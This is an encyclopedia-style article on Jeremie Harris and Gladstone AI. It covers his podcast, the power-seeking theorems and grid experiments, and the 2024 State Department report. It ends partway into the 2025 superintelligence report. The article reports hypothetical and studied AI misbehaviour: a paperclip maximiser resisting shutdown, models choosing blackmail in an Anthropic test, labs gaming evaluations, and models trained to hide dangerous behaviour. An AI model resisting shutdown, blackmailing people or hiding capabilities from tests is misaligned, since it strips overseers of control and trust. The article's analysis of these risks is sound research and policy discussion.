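# Jeremie Harris: Gladstone AI, Last Week in AI and AI risk as a national-security problem

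## Harris's background and the Towards Data Science podcast, to 2022

Jeremie Harris is co-founder and chief executive of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, and co-hosts the weekly news podcast Last Week in AI with Andrey Kurenkov. He is best known for *Defense in Depth*, a report commissioned by the US State Department and published in March 2024. GZERO Media reported that it likens the risks of advanced AI to those of weapons of mass destruction. Researchers and philosophers had argued for years that a very capable AI system might escape human control. Harris's work matters mostly because he took that argument to national-security officials, whom he was briefing months before ChatGPT made AI an everyday political subject.

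### From physics to AI safety

Harris took a master's degree in biological physics at the University of Toronto and began a doctorate on paradoxes in quantum mechanics at the University of Ottawa, then dropped out to start companies with his brother Edouard, who had finished a PhD. The fullest account of these years is SuperDataScience's *AGI* (2022), an interview with the data scientist Jon Krohn. The brothers' first product was a restaurant recommendation engine, which by Harris's account nobody wanted. Their next, SharpestMinds, started around 2017 and did better. It paired people looking for data-science jobs with mentors working in the field, who collected a share of the student's salary only if the student got hired. Coding bootcamps already used such contracts, but they spread the risk over many students and so could neglect any one of them. Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley startup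 programme, admitted SharpestMinds in 2018.

The brothers had worried about AI since about 2015, when they read a two-part post by Tim Urban on the blog Wait But Why. They changed careers because of GPT-3, a language model that the AI company OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in a text, yet it could also translate, write essays and code, and do simple sums. Earlier AI systems could typically do only one task, such as recognising faces.

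Harris explained the jump to Krohn by comparing a model to a student learning calculus. The student needs a textbook, which corresponds to the data, and has to put in the work, which corresponds to training compute, the total arithmetic used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The student also needs a large enough brain; a bird would fail at calculus however long it studied. Brain size corresponds to the number of parameters, or model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, roughly ten times as many as the next largest system. Increasing data, compute and parameters together is called scaling, and Harris saw no obvious point at which it would stop improving models.

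Harris was imprecise with numbers. He told Krohn that GPT-3 had about 2% as many parameters as the human brain has synapses. Krohn looked it up and said 0.02%. Harris misheard this as 0.2% and answered that the largest systems were growing tenfold every year, so the error delayed the cause for alarm by only a year. With Krohn's figure, the delay would be two years. Harris's reply is reasonable only if the tenfold growth continues and parameters can be compared to synapses, which Harris himself called a bad comparison.

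In that conversation, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine able to learn any intellectual task a person can. Gladstone's 2024 report defines it as AI that outperforms humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains. Superintelligence is AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Harris thought the gap between AGI and superintelligence would hardly matter. He reasoned that if $100 million of computing bought an AGI, $200 million would buy something smarter, and that an AGI could do AI research itself. According to the programme's written summary, he thought AGI "very likely" by 2030 or 2035. He was more careful in the interview, where he called three-year forecasts alarmist and ten-year ones mainstream, and gave 2030 and 2035 as dates that other people named.

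By the time of that interview, in April 2022, Harris had left SharpestMinds and was running an AI safety company called Mercurius with Edouard. By October, in Towards Data Science's *New Research* (2022), he was introducing Edouard as one of his co-founders at Gladstone AI. He did not explain on either occasion whether Gladstone was Mercurius under a new name or a second company. Gladstone's founding date is also unclear, but the name was in public use by October 14, 2022, when Edouard Harris and simonsdsuo linked their research to Gladstone's website in *Instrumental convergence* (2022).

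### The podcast

Harris's podcast grew out of SharpestMinds. It ran for five episodes as Mind the Machines, offering career advice to people trying to get into data science, before the founder of the Towards Data Science blog proposed putting it under the blog's better-known name. By 2021 Harris was running a series on emerging problems in machine learning, and the guests included many of the people then working on AI risk, though late episodes still covered data quality, genomics and AI on the blockchain.

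Evan Hubinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came on the podcast to discuss how anyone could know that a superintelligent AI was trying to do what its makers had asked. He distinguishes outer alignment failures, in which developers ask for the wrong thing, from inner alignment failures, in which they ask for the right thing but training produces a system that pursues something else. Andy Jones, an independent researcher, had found that in some settings small, cheap models can be used to predict the abilities of large ones. This mattered to safety researchers who could not afford the $5 million that training GPT-3 may have cost. Sam Bowman of New York University discussed "under-claiming", researchers' habit of playing down what AI can do. In his notes for Towards Data Science, Harris sides with Bowman, arguing that false modesty makes safety work look less urgent, but he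 grants that predicting that AGI will arrive within a year also harms the field.

In April 2021, Harris interviewed the sceptic Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, for *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021). Mitchell objected to a stock example in which a superintelligent machine, told to stop climate change, kills everyone. It seemed contradictory to her that a machine could be so intelligent and have so little common sense. She also rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that intelligence and goals vary independently, and argued that human-level intelligence has to develop in a society, absorbing values as children do.

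Harris said the worry was a solution nobody had foreseen, like King Midas getting exactly what he asked for, rather than a blunder as crude as killing everyone. Mitchell called this a good counter-argument and added her own example, the environmental cost of Bitcoin mining, though she thought unintelligent machines with too much autonomy were more likely to cause such harm. He asked for odds, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe would be worth acting on. She would not put a number on something so poorly defined. He then cited human monsters as proof that intelligence can come without care for others. She dismissed this because such people still grew up among other people. His better question was whether a machine brought up in society could be brought up badly. She said that was possible but distant.

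They also disagreed about scaling. Mitchell was impressed by GPT-3's fluency but did not believe that a larger version would become generally intelligent. She said that a system passing an hours-long Turing test with expert judges would shift her view, and Harris praised her for naming such a test. A year later, talking to Krohn, he in effect answered her main point. He argued that evolution rewarded humans who cooperated, while developers were scaling up AI on objectives that had nothing to do with cooperation. So any decency humans developed along with their intelligence is weak evidence about machines. This answers the evolutionary part of Mitchell's argument better than the part about upbringing, because developers could in principle choose to train a system among people.

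Harris also interviewed Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, in the June 2021 Towards Data Science episode *The case against (worrying about) existential risk from AI* (2021). Harris told Krohn that neither sceptic had convinced him, but that listeners should hear them.

### Why power is useful for almost any goal

The argument Harris found most persuasive rests on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Schools that chase test scores, for example, end up teaching to the test. The same problem arises in AI because developers train a model by giving it a number to increase. An image classifier that has seen cows only in green fields may learn to detect fields instead of cows. Making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend is called the alignment problem, and Harris considered failure catastrophic, telling Krohn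 that if you push any number far enough, "you will eventually destroy the world".

Harris retold the story of the paperclip maximiser, which links failures like the confused cow detector's to the end of the world. A factory orders an AGI to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine can't make any if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that. It also has a reason to acquire more processing power and more iron, including the iron in human blood. Researchers call aims of this kind instrumental goals because they serve nearly any final goal. If the machine pursues them in ways its developers can no longer stop or correct, the result is a loss of control.

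Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had put the idea behind this story into formal terms by 2016. The version that Harris relied on came from Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University. AXRP (2021), a podcast on alignment research, lists his co-authors on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) as Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli. They treat an agent as something that moves between states and collects a reward in each, and they define the POWER of a state s as

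POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in the state itself, and V*(s) is the most the agent can collect from that state onwards if it acts perfectly. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. E is an average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. A state has high POWER if an agent starting there would do well whatever its goal turned out to be.

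In a simple example, an agent has two possible moves. One leads to shutdown, where it stays for good. The other leads to a junction, from which it must go on to room A, B or C and stay there. Every place has a random reward between 0 and 1. Shutdown's reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. At the junction the agent can choose the best of three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4, so the junction's POWER is 3/4. A patient agent, one that barely minds a step's delay, will head for whichever of the four final places has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be that place, so the agent avoids shutdown for three goals out of four, or nine out of ten if there are nine rooms. It does so because the junction leads to more options, not because it wishes to survive.

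Harris interviewed Turner in Towards Data Science's *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?* and returned to the subject in October 2022 with his brother Edouard, who had asked what happens when two such agents share a world. On a three-by-three grid, Edouard let a simulated human learn the best way to collect its rewards, then let a simulated AI learn the best response. He kept the human's behaviour fixed while the AI learned, because a computer would think so fast that people would seem to stand still. He repeated this for many pairs of goals and calculated each agent's POWER in all 81 combinations of positions.

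If the two had identical goals, the human had more POWER when the AI was in the centre, where it had the most moves. If their goals were unrelated, the human did best in the centre with the AI in a corner. Although their goals did not conflict in the second case, the human was worse off on average when the AI had more options. According to *Summary of the sequence*, the agents tend to compete "unless we make an active effort to align their terminal goals".

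In his write-up for Towards Data Science, Harris calls this the first experimental demonstration of power-seeking in AI. That description is generous, because the agents were perfect optimisers with randomly drawn goals, computed on a small grid. The set-up also made the AI dominant from the start, since it knew exactly what the human would do, while the human had learned its own behaviour without knowing that the AI existed. Edouard Harris accepted that this described a limiting case and not the period in which people and machines learn at comparable speeds.

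The same gap is the main objection to Turner's theorems. Harris writes that they cover the overwhelming majority of objectives that people might train an AI to achieve. But the theorems count possible reward functions, and developers do not choose those at random. If developers choose a goal for which shutdown is the best outcome whenever someone asks for it, it doesn't matter that most other goals would favour staying on. Training also need not produce a perfect optimiser, or even a system with one fixed goal. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the use of such theorems to argue that AI threatens humanity.

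A partial reply is that developers are trying to build better optimisers, so the idealised case becomes a better guide as they succeed. This answers the point about perfection but not the one about how goals get chosen. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the claim has some truth but may predict little, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Tests on real models came only later. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes an Anthropic study in which leading models, made to choose between failing a task and doing harm such as blackmail, consistently chose harm. The study provides evidence about trained systems, which the grids could not, but a forced choice between two options shows little about what a model does when it has others.

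### Taking the argument to governments

By April 2022 Harris had briefed senior people in the Canadian cabinet, the UK Cabinet Office and the US Departments of State, Homeland Security and Defense. Edouard did the technical work, while Jeremie spent much of his time sending cold emails to politicians and officials. He had learned to open with risks officials could already picture rather than the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He told SuperDataScience that he began with malicious use, such as one person using a language model to send a million personalised phishing emails, then moved to accidents, and then to misaligned AI as an accident on a much larger scale. Mercurius had built a public website, AI Tracker, that followed new models and how people might misuse them. It planned to use paid work on present dangers to subsidise research on alignment.

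Harris was open about this being a sales strategy, but it was also a theory of how institutions form. He expected that governments would one day have to treat AI as they treat nuclear and biological weapons, and he wanted bodies set up for existing problems to be in place for the later ones. The strategy is weak in that the two kinds of problem may need different remedies. For example, a filter that stops a criminal from writing phishing emails does not correct a model that pursues the wrong goal.

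Krohn suggested that rivalry between the great powers would make the pitch easier. Harris said that was the argument to avoid, because officials who hear that another country is ahead conclude that they should spend more and go faster, while alignment remains unsolved. He preferred to stress public safety, because China, Russia and the United States all had reason to fear a lone attacker with a powerful model and could start cooperating on that threat. He also did not want AI stopped for good. He thought a well-aligned AGI might be the only dependable protection against engineered viruses and other catastrophes, which were getting easier to cause every year.

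The Towards Data Science podcast ended on October 19, 2022 with *TDS Podcast Finale*, a solo episode in which Harris reviewed GPT-3, the paperclip story and reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. He was leaving to start a Gladstone AI podcast that would take one new model each week and explain its uses, then how people might abuse it, then its relevance to alignment. He had been briefing officials in the same order.

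## The report for the US State Department, 2022 to 2024

A week after Harris's last Towards Data Science episode, the US State Department invited bids for a study of the dangers of advanced AI. According to the State Department's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022), bidding opened on October 26 and closed on November 28, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The department offered $250,000 and expected to make one award. It wanted an assessment of intentional and accidental harms, including those from misaligned AI.

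Gladstone had helped create this demand. In TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the Harris brothers recalled that officials at their early briefings agreed the risks were serious but thought some other team should deal with them. In late 2021 the brothers found the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which handles chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. It put the study out to tender to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract. The department's interest in misalignment is therefore weak evidence that anyone had reached Gladstone's view independently.

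GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded in 2021. Jeremie Harris was lead author of the first of the two documents Gladstone delivered, a background study titled *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023). Edouard Harris led the second, an action plan titled *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), which is dated February 26, 2024 and came out on March 11. The plan took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than 200 people. Its first page states that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government.

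### Two risks and a race

The plan addresses two risks, weaponization and loss of control. Weaponization is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through cyberattacks on power grids, biological weapons or swarms of robots. In the survey, Harris and colleagues argue that AI differs from older weapons because anyone who steals or buys a powerful model can adapt it for such uses for a few hundred dollars. To argue that loss of control is a risk, they use the power-seeking argument that Harris had been making since his podcast days.

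Harris and colleagues cite four sources for the claim that AI is creating risks comparable to weapons of mass destruction: their own survey, Turner's paper on power-seeking, a tweet about malware by Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only the survey reviews what existing systems could do. The other three are theory or expert opinion, which may be right but would not persuade an official who doubted the experts.

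Gladstone argues that competition between frontier AI labs makes both risks worse. The first company to build AGI would probably collect most of the profits, so a lab benefits immediately from scaling up its models and much less from safety work that earns nothing. A lab that slows down alone loses ground and may not make the world safer, because its rivals carry on. This is Gladstone's main reason for government intervention, and it holds even if every lab's managers are sincere about safety.

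### The five lines of effort

The report's title comes from the security principle of using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. Gladstone grouped its proposed controls into five lines of effort.

Interim safeguards come first because the authors feared that AI would advance faster than ordinary lawmaking. Over one to three years, the executive branch would set up an AI Observatory to monitor AI developments, impose temporary safety rules on developers, create a task force to oversee them, and tighten export controls on the advanced AI supply chain. Under the second line of effort, preparedness, officials would get training in AI, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency and write contingency plans. TIME pointed out that Gladstone earns its income by briefing officials on AI, so it had a commercial interest in the training.

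The third line of effort would pay for technical standards and safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on an AGI. Gladstone did not want regulators to rely heavily on evaluations, the tests that labs run to find out whether a model can do dangerous things. A test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Gladstone also warned that a lab that knows the questions can adjust a model to pass, and that teaching a model to hide a dangerous behaviour is easier than removing the behaviour.

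The fourth and most disputed proposal would need legislation from Congress. A new Frontier AI Systems Administration would license the training and release of powerful models, and developers would face civil and criminal liability. The agency would also have emergency powers. According to *On the Gladstone Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), these ranged from suspending one company's licence to imposing a general moratorium, with a right to sue afterwards if the order proved unjustified. The report also recommended that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison as a penalty. Users who have a model's weights can cheaply strip out its safety training, and nobody can recall weights after release. Edouard Harris told TIME that he and his co-authors had looked hard for an alternative. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and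 International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe.

The last line of effort partly addresses that question by extending the rules abroad. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied with a treaty, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the supply of chips. Export licences might require chips that can report whether they are being used in a large training run. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why China would sign such a treaty or what would happen if it refused.

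### Breakout timelines

Gladstone based the strictness of its proposed limits on computing on the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that equals a given state of the art. Arms-control specialists use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country needs to produce enough material for a nuclear bomb. Regulators would ask contingency planners how much warning they need, then set limits to provide it. In the plan's example, the target is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, under worst-case assumptions.

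The following arithmetic is an illustration, not Gladstone's own calculation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so the actor needs

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

An H100, the Nvidia chip that labs were then buying in bulk, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In practice, a training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The actor therefore needs roughly 1,100 chips. Meta planned to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, enough in principle to do the same training in under two days. An 18-month breakout timeline would mean limiting unlicensed developers to a tiny fraction of the chips one large company could buy.

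Better algorithms make the limit harder to maintain. If they halved the compute needed each year, then after one year the same 1,100 chips could train a GPT-4 equivalent in nine months, and after three years in just over two. To keep the training time at 18 months, the regulator would have to lower the limit to about 560 chips after one year and 140 after three. Annual halving is not an extreme assumption. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s training runs could use 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, and that algorithmic progress could make this equivalent to a million times GPT-4's compute. The extra factor of 1,000 equals about ten halvings.

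Gladstone acknowledged that controlling AI through compute might eventually become impractical, and suggested that the new agency explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient. It conceded that this might hurt American industry and prove unworkable. According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone's examples of such research included FlashAttention, a faster way of running a standard part of language models. In its survey, Gladstone credits FlashAttention with speeding up training by up to threefold, which alone would cut an 18-month breakout timeline to six months.

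Limiting compute by law also gives developers more reason to find methods that need less of it, which makes compute a worse measure of danger. This is an example of Goodhart's law, Harris's own favourite argument. LawAI, a legal research institute, later wrote that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete", but still preferred compute thresholds to ones based on the developer's size, provided regulators could update them quickly. The agency Gladstone proposed would have had that power.

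### The dispute over the compute tiers

The plan illustrates licensing with four tiers. Tier 1 would cover models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Tier 2 would start at that threshold, Tier 3 at 10^24 and Tier 4 at 10^25. A model could also enter Tier 3 by scoring 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Developers of Tier 3 models would have to guard the weights closely, because a leak could not be undone. Nobody could train a Tier 4 model until there was better evidence that people could control it.

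Mowshowitz supported the structure but objected that the compute thresholds would ban models already in public use. Epoch's estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra in Tier 4. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, is in Tier 3, though Mowshowitz thought publishing its weights would do little harm. He called 10^27 FLOP the lowest realistic level for a ban and expected any actual limit to be closer to 10^28, a thousand times Gladstone's figure. Ben Brooks, another commentator who had read the plan closely, also treated the thresholds as proposals.

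Edouard Harris replied under Mowshowitz's post that the plan's figures were examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds. He said the plan left the choice open because any fixed number would soon be out of date. He approvingly quoted TIME's account that the ban might start just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini. That fits a limit of 10^25 only if GPT-4 used less than half the compute that Epoch estimated.

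Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway, so an author should choose examples worth adopting. The correction also leaves part of the objection unanswered. If Gladstone's principles and worst-case assumptions lead to a ban on GPT-4, a regulator who finds that absurd has to accept a shorter breakout timeline or relax the assumptions. Gladstone allowed for both but did not say how much safety would be lost.

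Allen doubted that the government would adopt such a ban. American policy in 2024 required more reporting for training runs above a compute threshold but did not make them illegal, and he expected that policy to continue "absent some kind of exogenous shock".

### The evidence from inside the labs

Gladstone's most striking evidence came from anonymous lab employees. One told Gladstone that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. An expert with direct knowledge of practices at a third, unnamed lab believed the lab was gaming its evaluations. Others complained about security against theft, a central subject of Gladstone's next report.

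These are only a few of more than 200 interviewees, and the plan gives no figures for how many of the others agreed with them. Mowshowitz, who already believed most of what they said, wrote that a sceptic could fairly assume they were the most worried people Gladstone had met. Harris, however, told GZERO that his team had spoken to executives, sceptics and the staff who build new capabilities as well as to safety researchers, and had asked government weapons experts to attack its conclusions. But he also told TIME that Gladstone had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who feared that their labs were heading for catastrophe, a reputation that will bring it more worried people than contented ones.

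The numerical estimates are weaker still. *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, by Egan, reported that lab experts had put the chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. Edouard Harris wrote on Twitter that Gladstone had polled "a handful" of researchers in December 2023, but he gave the question as the chance of ending up "on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. People would notice an incident, but the world could be on a path to catastrophe for years without anyone being able to tell, so nobody could know at the end of 2024 whether answers to Harris's version of the question had been wrong. Gladstone itself called the estimates informal and probably biased.

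Gladstone could have run a proper survey by asking its 200 contacts a standard set of questions and publishing the counts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Most of those researchers did not work at the few labs that interested Gladstone, so their answers could not replace its interviews. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that he saw both "a lot of hype" and real threats in Gladstone's report (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024).

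Later statements support Gladstone's claim that lab employees were worried, though not its percentages. In September 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted named employees who feared human extinction. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Harris had told TIME much the same about the people who follow the risks most closely. That month Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considered racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured binding rules to slow all the labs down. One would expect this view if the labs are caught in the race that Gladstone described.

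### The case against the cure

Someone can accept all of this evidence and still reject the plan. Mowshowitz thought the report left out the best argument against its plan, which is that governments regulate badly. Legislators and lobbyists rewrite a careful proposal, officials apply it in ways its designers did not intend, and later governments extend it. Regulatory capture is also a danger, because the largest companies can learn to use the rules against smaller rivals. Licensing seems especially exposed to this, since OpenAI or Google can afford a large compliance department and a new competitor may not be able to. Mowshowitz still favoured regulation because he thought doing nothing was worse, but he wanted the report to include that argument.

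They responded to the charge that regulation would make America lose its lead. By his summary, they argued that the rules would leave most AI companies alone, but acknowledged that the few companies covered would slow down. They added that security rules would help the country compete, because a rival that steals a model gets the benefit of American research for almost nothing. That last point is good, but it supports guarding the weights, not banning training. Mowshowitz expected the ban, at the example thresholds, to drive development to Britain and other friendly countries. The authors also granted that regulation could do harm if AI advanced more slowly than they expected.

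### What became of the proposals

By late 2026 the US government had acted on several of the subjects in the plan but had adopted few of the legal measures it proposed. Gladstone did not necessarily influence these actions. The government had restricted chip exports to China before Gladstone won the award, and President Biden had issued an order on AI safety four months before the plan was finished.

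The State Department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors. The office that paid for the study kept working on AI. In 2024 it offered $2 million, eight times the study's budget, through *Increasing Cyber and Physical Security of Global Artificial Intelligence Research and Development*. In 2026 the State Department's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models* invited proposals for preventing the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology.

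President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 touched on the first three lines of effort. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed its section on federal evaluations of national-security risks from frontier models, which overlaps with the job of Gladstone's AI Observatory. On preparedness, the plan includes measures to add AI to the government's cyber incident response plans (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The think tank IST praised the plan's support for research on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings, but thought the plan neglected how powerful future systems might become. IAPS, another think tank, noted that the plan called only for "exploration" of ways to verify the location of chips, whereas Gladstone had also wanted to know what the chips were computing.

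The fifth line of effort, which included a treaty and an International AI Agency, remained a proposal. In September 2026, Curi and colleagues said AI companies were practically begging for regulation or a global pause while going ahead at full speed.

Congress did not create the licensing agency Gladstone had proposed. Beall had left the firm to start Americans for AI Safety, a political action committee that aimed to get a safety law passed by the end of 2024, but no such law passed. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI later asked for federal institutions that could evaluate frontier systems. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine some models before release. Many of its standards are classified, according to CNN.

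The voluntary framework is far weaker than the system Gladstone proposed, in which Congress would have given an agency power to write binding rules and to license training as well as release. Companies can decline to take part, and CNN described American AI companies as still more or less responsible for policing themselves.

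## The 2025 report on a US superintelligence project

In April 2025, Jeremie and Edouard Harris published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report on how the United States could build superintelligence under government protection and stop China from stealing or sabotaging the work (Harris and Harris, 2025). Thirteen months earlier, in *Defense in Depth*, Gladstone had instead worked out how Washington could restrain the frontier AI labs.

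### The Manhattan Project debate

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner did the most to bring the idea to Washington. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking, after he criticised its security in an internal memo. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that officials would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that the national-security state would then get heavily involved. Edouard Harris told Nathan Labenz in *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that almost everyone in government whose work touched on the subject had read the essay or knew about it.

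In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by the think tank MEI. SCSP, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for "moonshot" programmes in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. By March 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). That month Schmidt himself opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argued that it would provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

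Perrigo wrote in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that the Harris report was hawkish in tone but argued neither for nor against such a project. That is fair to most of the text, which covers practical problems a project would have to solve, but less fair to the conclusion, where the brothers write that only a substantial American lead can succeed.

They spent twelve months on the work and interviewed over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, former intelligence officers, lab researchers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Most are anonymous, and the public version is partly redacted, with gaps of random length so that nobody can guess the missing words. The brothers told Perrigo that the full text had circulated in the Trump White House, which did not respond to his request for comment. Withholding attack methods makes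 sense, but the redactions also cover several recommendations and much of the plan for slowing China down, so outsiders cannot judge the riskiest part of the strategy.

### Data centres and their supply chains

In November 2024 the brothers toured a working data centre with former special forces operators, who looked for ways to put it out of action. One operator said that a strike on a key component could cost less than $20,000. Another attack would cost less than $30,000. The site's head of security told the brothers that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year, so either attack could close the $2 billion facility for that long.

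Nobody tested that finding, which rests on the judgement of people who had carried out similar operations and of one man who would have had to deal with the damage. But Harris and Harris estimate that a fix would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, and $300,000 is 0.015% of the price of the building.

Repairs would be slow because many large electrical parts are on back order for years. Chinese companies make a lot of these parts and are the only suppliers of some. The brothers expect deliveries to American data centres to slow as China diverts parts to its own data centres. They admit this would look just like an ordinary shortage, which makes the prediction hard to test.

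They also worry about ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm that makes 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers. These small chips monitor a server's temperature, power and memory, and keep running when the server is off. The brothers name no case of tampering with the chips, and the market share shows only dependence on one supplier. They do cite reports of back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers. A few weeks later, Reuters reported unexplained communication devices in Chinese solar equipment and batteries, citing two anonymous people. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the article "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for details and named sources, which readers could also ask of much of the Harris report.

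The brothers' figures on AI chips are easier to check. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, has a factory in Arizona that they expected to process about 20,000 silicon wafers a month. They assume that 80% of its output is usable and that a wafer yields 60 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a year the factory could therefore make

20,000 × 0.8 × 12 × 60 ≈ 11.5 million chips

if it made nothing else, though in fact it mostly made chips for iPhones. An AI processor also needs packaging, the step that connects it to memory and power. TSMC could package about 11 million H100s a year, almost all of them in Taiwan. Intel could package roughly 3.5 million more, partly in North America. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States might be able to make far more chips than it could finish.

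The brothers rate protection against theft on a five-level scale that AI security researchers published in 2024. Level 5 is for systems that would be top-priority targets for the most capable states. An expert who works with the labs told them that even level 4 would take 18 months to two years to reach, and that level 5 would almost certainly require new buildings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and that security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start. Greg Allen, who had doubted that the government would adopt Gladstone's 2024 proposals, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already obtained Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking and that Chinese intelligence was far more capable.

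### Espionage and stolen weights

Harris and Harris write that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. While they were preparing the 2024 report, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said there was a running joke that their own employer was the leading Chinese AI lab. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had also learned of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision.

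For the 2025 report, a former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the weights of the company's most valuable model and copy them out undetected. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated".

Such flaws show only that theft was possible. The public cases the brothers cite include Chinese hackers who sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff and a former Google engineer who passed trade secrets to Chinese firms. None is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in 2024 that no stolen model had ever turned up. He thought it very unlikely that every thief had kept quiet, and guessed that nobody had yet made a serious attempt, perhaps because spy agencies were saving their agents inside the labs for a more valuable model. The lack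 of leaks is good evidence against frequent theft by many countries, but weaker evidence against one or two careful thefts by a state that wanted the model for itself.

A company can also copy much of what a stronger model does without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing it with OpenAI's models. Distillation requires only the ability to put questions to the stronger model, but it produces an imitation, while someone who steals the weights has the original. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

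Mowshowitz had already listed spying and distillation (training on the outputs of American models) as separate sources of Chinese progress. Guarded buildings and vetted staff offer little protection against distillation, because a lab that sells access to a model has to let customers query it.

Chinese labs also make their own discoveries. The brothers credit DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made its computing more than ten times as efficient. A company that can do this will keep advancing after American labs tighten their security.

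### Suspicion of Chinese researchers

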